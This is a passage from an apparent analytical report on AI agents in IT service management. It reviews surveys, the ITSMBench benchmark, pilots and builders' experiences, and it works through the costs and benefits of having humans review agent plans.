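More independent evidence comes mostly from surveys, which record managers' opinions instead of counting correct tickets. Gartner (2026) surveyed 782 infrastructure and operations leaders in late 2025. They reported that 28% of their AI projects fully succeeded and met expectations for financial return, while 20% failed outright. 53% of the leaders said their successes were in ITSM. Failures were most common where AI was supposed to repair systems automatically or manage workflows across them. This broadly matches ITSMBench, where answering questions is easy and changing several systems is hard, though the survey predates the models tested in the benchmark.

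Other surveys report better results, but they asked different questions. In ITSM.tools' *The State of AI in IT for 2026*, 67% of respondents called their return on AI positive and 3% called it negative. *AI in ITSM is delivering ROI*, published by the vendor OpenText, describes a survey of 127 technology leaders at large companies. Of these, 91% saw a measurable return but only 26% saw a significant one, which is close to Gartner's 28%. Most companies seem to gain something from AI in IT support, and about a quarter seem to gain as much as they hoped.

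Laske and colleagues estimate that 20–50% of the companies in the market already use AI applications for ITSM, but they say most of these products have yet to deliver agentic abilities "beyond marketing hype". Many companies can therefore be using AI for ITSM while it does little work unattended.

Agents that companies use tend to work under close supervision. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) gathered data from developers in many industries and found that 68% of the agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 74% depend mainly on people to evaluate their work. An ITSMBench agent must finish the whole job alone, which makes the test more demanding than most of these deployments.

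Ahuja and colleagues' pilot is the closest of these studies to a field test of the work in ITSMBench. It lasted ten weeks and covered 100 Windows computers of a type that causes many support calls. Its main result, that employees could solve 82% of cases without the support team, is an AI model's estimate rather than a count of repaired computers. The estimate covers only the 60 of 153 sessions that resembled an old case in the company's records. The 82% combines the 39% of cases rated with high confidence and the 43% rated with medium confidence. The high-confidence cases amount to about 23 sessions, or 15% of all 153.

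In the same automatic evaluation, the agent scored lowest on finding the root cause, with 7.1 out of 10, compared with 8.5 for understanding the problem. That fits ITSMBench's finding that agents often stop at a plausible explanation. But AI evaluations of support work can be unreliable. *Before the Ticket* used two AI judges and found that the choice of judge and the length of the answers changed the comparison enough that a fair report has to mention both.

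### What builders have learned

*We built an AI agent for ServiceNow* (King and Mendis, 2026) describes a tool their company made for ServiceNow administrators. At first the tool clicked through web pages as a person would, and the company later connected it directly to the programming interfaces. It runs with the permissions of the person using it. Someone reviews and approves every change before the agent makes it, and the team can roll changes back.

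A four-person team tried it on a live system. They used it, among other things, to create catalogue items, the forms and workflows behind the services employees can request. Creating an item used to take hours or days, and sometimes up to two weeks. The tool generated one in about 20 seconds, though people still had to check it. Costs fell by 80% according to a heading in the article, but the text gives this as the saving the team expects once it uses the tool for all new items.

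King and Mendis had trouble getting the agent to read the company's requirements documents reliably. They also found that the real problems were narrower and more repetitive than they had planned for. They advise starting with one workflow that is repetitive, high-volume, easy to measure and easy to reverse.

*What we learned watching service teams put an AI Workforce to work*, Atomicwork's account of its customers' experience, partly agrees. It recommends agents for work that a company could give to a new employee with a runbook. The work should have clear limits, start from a definite event and consist of one job. It advises against asking an agent to find the one important alert among ten thousand. But it also tells companies to give an agent a whole role, such as network operations, whereas King and Mendis would start with a single workflow. Gartner's survey supports starting small, since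 many leaders blamed their failures on expecting too much too quickly.

The article also says that customers most valued the cases where no person handled the ticket. Its example is a phishing email that an agent detected, analysed and contained while the security team slept. Nadia Rahman's false invoice, the sample task in ITSMBench, would call for much the same work, and no model on the benchmark's leaderboard scores as high as 50%. Atomicwork would presumably answer that its customers limit what each agent can access and log every action. Those controls limit the damage an agent can do, but they don't help it notice a second infected laptop.

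### When human review pays

An employee who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot usually loses some time and has to ask again. When an agent makes a wrong change to a system, a technician has to fix it, and other employees may lose time too. If a faulty change locks 40 people out of an application for half an hour, the company loses 20 working hours, which cost far more than using any model to handle a ticket.

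A person can prevent this by approving the agent's plan before it acts, but reviewing takes time too. Suppose the technician spots every bad plan and then does the job by hand. Using the agent saves time only if:

review time < agent's success rate × time to do the job by hand

If a hard case takes a technician 90 minutes and the agent is right half the time, reviewing the agent's plan has to take less than 45 minutes to save time. With a 30-minute review, the technician spends an average of 75 minutes per case, including redoing the cases the agent gets wrong, which is only a sixth less than without the agent. An agent with a 50% success rate is therefore not very useful under full review unless its plans are quick to check.

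If the company would otherwise let the agent act alone, the question is whether the review prevents enough damage. It pays when a failure costs more than:

cost of review / (failure rate × share of failures the reviewer catches)

If a technician costs $48 an hour, a five-minute review of a routine account reset costs $4. If the agent fails 5% of the time and the reviewer catches 80% of its failures, the review saves money only when a failure costs more than $100, which is unlikely for a reset. A 30-minute review of a hard case costs $24. If the agent fails 50% of the time and the reviewer catches 60% of its failures, the review saves money when a failure costs more than $80, and a botched network change could easily cost that much.

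Ahuja and colleagues built a similar distinction into their agent. Fixed rules sort each proposed command by risk. The agent runs low-risk commands automatically, explains moderate-risk ones and asks for the user's consent, and can't run high-risk ones. It checks the computer after each step and prefers changes it can undo. User consent is the weak point, because an employee who needs IT support may not be able to judge a technical fix. A technician would be a better reviewer for changes that affect anyone else.

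Reviewing the agent's understanding of the job can matter as much as reviewing its commands. *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (2026) tested 15 models on a real company's project to turn plain-language questions into database queries. The strongest models discovered over 80% of the requirements the testers had withheld, but only 25% of all delivery runs met the three conditions for acceptance. The paper recommends that people review both the requirements and the plan. On a service desk, a technician could ask what the agent thinks is wrong and what evidence it has before looking at any proposed change. For Rahman's alert, the technician could then ask who else received the invoice.
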